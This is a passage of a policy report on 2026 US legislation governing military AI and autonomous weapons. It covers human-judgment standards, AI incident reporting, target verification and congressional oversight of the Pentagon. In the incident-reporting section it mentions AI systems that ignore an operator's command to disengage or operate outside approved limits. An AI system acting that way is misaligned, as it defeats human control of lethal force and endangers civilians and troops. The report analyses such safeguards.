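Rep. Sara Jacobs's office lists one more provision, which would require the Pentagon, when updating these policies, to follow existing law on human involvement in nuclear launches. As described, it would prevent a careless rewrite from weakening the law but would not add a new limit.

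Section 1513 still leaves most of the substance to the Pentagon. The secretary would decide how much human involvement each category of system needs, and nothing would have to stop while officials wrote the rules. The section also calls for ways to field systems rapidly after their software or data changes. But retired Air Force Lieutenant General Bill Bender, who supports oversight of these tools, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that officials might be slow to loosen restrictions as the technology improved.

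The Pentagon would, however, have to report to Congress at least twice a year through 2032 on the systems it had reviewed under the new policies and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them. Those reports could cover targeting software, which the annual list of lethal autonomous weapons leaves out.

### Reporting AI failures

Section 1501 would create a central program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incidents would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, and near misses that could have caused significant harm. For the most serious cases, which need a department-wide response, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to correct the problem and confirm that any fixes were in place before continuing to use the system.

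Troops, civilian staff and contractors could report problems through a protected channel, and the Pentagon could not punish them for reporting in good faith. Jacobs's 2023 amendment had no such channel.

Jacobs's office credits her with creating the program, but the printed record doesn't show who did. The subcommittee's text, which names no author, already contained the full program, and her amendment added one phrase. She may well have asked for the program before the subcommittee published its draft, since she later sponsored a separate bill for it.

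The phrase may have less effect than she intended. According to the committee's summary of log 6657, the program "should capture" inappropriate reliance on AI outputs, but the amendment changes only the statement of the program's purpose. The definition of a reportable incident still depends mainly on what the AI system does. If an analyst approves a bad target after a careless glance, officials could argue that the failure was human and that nobody had to report it.

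Two colleagues did change the definition. Ro Khanna added systems whose operation raises concerns about control and autonomy, and George Whitesides, another California Democrat, added systems that ignore an operator's command to disengage. Whitesides also required the annual report to Congress to describe any incident that kills or injures a US service member. No such requirement covers incidents that kill or injure civilians, so if AI did contribute to a strike like the one in Minab, the report might include it only in a total.

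The committee approved the bill 44 to 12 around midnight on June 4, with only Democrats opposed, according to Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language*. As in 2025, Jacobs voted against a bill that contained her own AI provisions, for reasons that had little to do with AI. She objected to its $1.15 trillion cost and to the lack of limits on Trump's use of the military, including troop deployments in American cities and the strikes on Iran.

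The House passed the bill on July 22 with the incident reporting program in it. On August 31, Jacobs introduced the program as a separate bill with Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. "When AI fails at the Pentagon, the consequences can be deadly," she said in her office's announcement. The program could still become law through the separate bill if House and Senate negotiators drop it from the final defense act.

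## The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act and its prospects (2026)

On June 5, 2026, just after the House Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The order is one paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue an update and requires a review every year.

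The memorandum leaves most of the update's content open. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the president's general policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. "Controllability" here means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which an operator might do only after a bad strike. The memorandum criticizes rival countries for neglecting "appropriate human oversight," but it sets no standard for human judgment in American strikes.

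A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a hasty revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He had received no reply when NOTUS interviewed him the following week.

No new version of the directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the update without releasing it. Section 251 of the 2024 defense law would still require the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of an unreleased update within 30 days. It is unclear whether Jacobs has responded to the order, which her office's July announcement of a bill on the same subject does not mention.

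### What the bill would require

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced that bill on July 17 with Jacobs and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican. It is H.R. 9729, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026). It covers any use of force by the armed forces that involves an autonomous weapon system or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system." Each such use must be subject to "human command responsibility," and the defense secretary must set up procedures to:

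- identify each commander or operator responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating the use of force;
- provide "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" whenever the military decides to use the system for an intentionally lethal purpose;
- ensure, for five years after enactment, that a commander or operator verifies any target using "a secondary source or data that is not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence."

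The bill exempts US missile defense systems and other systems that stop weapons fired at the United States or its forces. Some exemption is sensible, since a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile. Unlike the directive's exemption for defensive weapons, however, the bill's does not require an operator who can intervene. The directive would still stay in force, because the bill's requirements add to it and to any successor.

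Within a year, the Pentagon would have to report to the armed services committees on its procedures and on how much they had prevented or delayed the use of force. Congress would learn about the law's drawbacks but not its benefits, since nobody would have to count the wrong targets that the checks caught.

The bill has no waiver clause, which may be its biggest advantage over the directive. The directive lets the deputy secretary waive senior review for a particular weapon, but the Pentagon could not waive the bill's requirements or remove them by rewriting its own policy.

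### Testing the wording

The bill's effect depends on a few words, including the "or" in "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop." An operator who watches ten drones on a screen and can abort their attacks is arguably providing oversight, even if nobody approves the strikes. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised "meaningful human oversight" in its announcement, but the bill omits "meaningful." Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* described the aim as ensuring that people make the final decision on lethal force, but the bill's text does not guarantee this.

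Removing the "or" would not fully solve the problem, because the clause governs the decision "to use such a system," which a commander could make once, at launch. Jacobs's 2025 request for a briefing on who authorizes each use of force has the same ambiguity.

The announcement also promises that commanders will retain "appropriate levels of human judgment," the directive's central standard. That phrase is not in the bill, whose long title refers instead to "appropriate levels of human command responsibility." The two differ because a commander can be responsible for a strike without exercising any judgment about the target.

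The target check is stricter. On a plain reading, someone would have to verify each target before the drone struck it, even if the drone chose that target after launch. This would rule out most offensive uses of weapons that pick their own targets. But the requirement would expire after five years, leaving a permanent rule that supervision might satisfy. The announcement doesn't explain the time limit.

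The check also does little to ensure the quality of the second source, which need not be recent or independent of the first and can be partly AI-generated. Outdated data reportedly contributed to the strike on the school in Minab. If two databases had carried the same old label, one could have "verified" the other. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before that strike, and a rule about sources doesn't help much if people ignore what the sources show.

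The bill also does not define "artificial intelligence-enabled system." Read broadly, the term covers targeting software such as Maven, so each of the more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran might have needed a second source. But the section's heading refers to AI-enabled "weapons systems," which would give the Pentagon a reason to exclude Maven. The omission is surprising because Jacobs had questioned the Pentagon's AI chief about that kind of software, and the House defense bill already covered it more clearly.

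"Intentionally lethal" is unclear too. A lawyer could argue that an attack on a tank is meant to destroy the vehicle, even though the crew will probably die. The target check and the duty to name a responsible person would still apply, because they cover any use of force.

The bill also contains a drafting error that a committee could easily fix. The new section it would add to title 10 is numbered 130g, but Congress gave that number to Jacobs's waiver notification rule in 2025.

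### Jacobs's reasons and Beyer's

Jacobs's main argument for the bill was that "AI mistakes on the battlefield have the potential to be catastrophic." In the announcement, she warned of civilian casualties, friendly fire, unintended escalation and decisions based on faulty data. She called the bill a "common-sense step" that would help the military keep pace with technology while respecting international humanitarian law and ethics.

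Beyer made the broader moral claim that "no machine should ever be given the power" to decide by itself to kill a person. He argued that machines cannot understand the value of a life or answer for war crimes. That objection would apply even if a machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

Jacobs's argument depends more on how well the technology works. If AI became clearly better than people at telling a tank from a tractor, misidentification would be a weaker reason to require human approval, though her concerns about escalation and ethics might remain. According to Just Security, a Senate bill from Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, would let the defense secretary waive a ban on autonomous lethal force in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained operators. Jacobs's bill, H.R. 9729, contains no such test, and she has not endorsed one in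 her statements on it.

### One strike under both sets of rules

Suppose senior officials have approved the tank-hunting drone from the earlier examples. At noon, a surveillance photograph shows enemy tanks in a valley. At 2:00 pm, a commander launches the drone, set to attack any tank of the same model in the valley within the next hour. At 2:40, its software mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, and the drone dives and kills the driver.

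Under the directive alone, the commander's decision at 2:00 could be all the human judgment required. The drone stayed within its area and time limits, and nobody had to look at the vehicle at 2:40. Investigators might still find that the commander had been careless or that the software was badly tested.

The bill would require the Pentagon to have procedures for identifying who authorized an attack, who supervised it and who could have ended it. An operator following a drone on a map might satisfy the oversight clause.

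Whether the driver survives would depend on what "target" means. If it means the vehicle, someone would have to check it before the drone dived, perhaps on live video, and would probably see that it was a bulldozer. If it means the group of tanks in the valley, the noon photograph might be enough, and the driver would still die. After five years, the requirement to check would expire, and the operator with the map could satisfy the law under either reading.

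### The Senate's language and Barrett's amendment

The Senate Armed Services Committee had finished its own defense bill on June 10. The bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and goes further than the directive in explaining what commanders must be able to do. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems must allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

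Section 1647 of the Senate bill would also write the directive's review process into law. It covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, and would require different levels of human judgment for two tiers of risk. Troops would have to learn how to question and override the systems' output. Just Security reports that the bill would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and, unlike Slotkin's bill, would allow no waiver of that ban.

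Despite the ban, the Arms Control Association concludes that the Senate bill largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses." A commander who can stop an attack has some control over it, but the bill does not require the commander to approve each target. Its testing rules also rely on an office whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds.

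Before joining Beyer and Jacobs, Barrett proposed a shorter measure as an amendment to the House defense bill. The amendment, dated June 23, would have banned using AI in offensive lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment." It took both that standard and its definition of an autonomous weapon from the directive "or any successor regulation," so the Pentagon could have narrowed the ban by changing the definition. H.R. 9729 instead contains its own definition. It is unclear whether the House voted on the amendment.

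| Measure | Human role in lethal force | Does it cover targeting software? | How could the Pentagon weaken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9729 | Oversight, approval or a human in the loop, plus a target check for five years | Unclear | By writing weak procedures |
| Barrett's amendment | Appropriate levels of human judgment | No | By redefining autonomous weapons in the directive |
| Senate committee bill | Appropriate judgment, with the ability to supervise and stop an attack | Yes | By setting low requirements for each risk tier |
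| House defense bill | The secretary decides for each category of system | Yes | By setting low requirements for each category |

Jacobs amended the House provisions in committee, and Just Security describes the directive update as hers. The provisions cover more of the targeting process than Barrett's amendment would have, but contain no comparable ban.

### Speed and adversaries

The best practical objection to human approval is that approval requires a working connection. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, points out that jamming, terrain or distance can cut a drone's link to its operator. A drone that then has to wait for approval may be useless.

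A drone that loses contact with its operator can sometimes still attack a target the operator chose. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight and continue the attack after losing the signal, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. But parked bombers are easier to choose in advance than tanks that scatter. A strict reading of the bill would sometimes prevent the military from striking moving targets.

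The objection that checking targets takes too long is weaker for planned attacks. US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. If a second-source check took ten minutes per target, 1,000 checks would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift each for 21 analysts. That is real work, but not much for a campaign of that size. Difficult targets, which most need checking, would take longer.

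Supporters of faster adoption also worry about falling behind. Hegseth told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" in military AI (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy can be outdated within six months and that lawmakers must consider what adversaries will bring to battle.

CSIS argues that Russia is learning from its autonomous V2U drone in Ukraine while the United States deliberates. But it is unclear how autonomous the V2U is. CSIS also writes that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy," though Russia has come closest.

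H.R. 9729 would restrict the use of force but not research, production or exercises. The military could still build autonomous weapons and test them against one another, and CSIS recommends starting experiments in training exercises. The bill would put US forces at a disadvantage only if they needed to use such weapons in a war without the human involvement it requires. That could happen, and the bill gives the president no emergency exception beyond defense against incoming weapons.

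### Approval as a formality

Other critics, including witnesses who spoke to Congress on September 16, warn that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Just Security warns that oversight can become a "procedural formality" if operators defer to the software and lose the expertise and confidence to question it. Just Security notes that in early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those figures may not reflect today's version, but they show why operators need to know when the software is likely to fail.

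The bill addresses over-trust through the second source, which at least gives the operator something to compare with the software's output. But the bill sets no minimum time for a check and no limit on how many targets one person may handle. The Senate's training requirement and Jacobs's "calibrated reliance" amendment address over-trust more directly, but neither guarantees an operator enough time. The three measures together would be stronger than any one of them.

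### Is a human already in the loop?

The Pentagon says it already does what the bill's sponsors want. An official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." But the directive permits weapons that pick their own targets, so it does not require a human in the loop.

The official may be right about current practice. The defense company Anduril makes Altius drones that can recognize and track targets by themselves, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether to attack, according to Just Security. But that restriction is a choice about how to use the drone, and a military under pressure could choose differently.

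A law requiring a person to approve every lethal strike would change little today if people already do so, and if they don't, the Pentagon's assurance that they do is wrong. The remaining argument against a law is that the military may need more freedom in a future war. This argument is serious but hard to reconcile with a promise that a human will always be in the loop.

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 reissue, supports legislation but does not share all of the Democrats' fears. He told NOTUS that he was less worried about the new revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but that Congress could make a difference by enshrining "the centrality of the human in making the decision about the use of force." His case for legislation is persuasive because even a reliable weapon can attack something that a person would have chosen to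 spare. It supports the bill's purpose more clearly than its wording, which does not specify when that decision takes place.

### The position in December 2026

H.R. 9729 has not become law, and neither chamber appears to have voted on it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January. Axios called the annual defense bill the most likely vehicle for limits on military AI, so the sponsors' best chance was probably to get parts of their text into that bill.

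By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On December 4, Faisal (2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*) cited a Bloomberg report that leaders expected to release the final package as soon as that week. It is not yet known which AI provisions will survive.

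The negotiators can adopt the Senate's detailed rules and ban, adopt the House's instruction to update the directive, or combine the two. In July, Just Security called it "highly likely" that at least some of the safeguards would become law. According to its description of the bills, neither includes the second-source check, the strictest part of the proposal Jacobs co-sponsored.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its capacity to use these weapons. It requested roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal year 2027, according to CSIS, up from the $225 million the group started with in late 2025. Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reported on December 2, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that a memo issued two months after the proposal set near-term deadlines for establishing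 the command.
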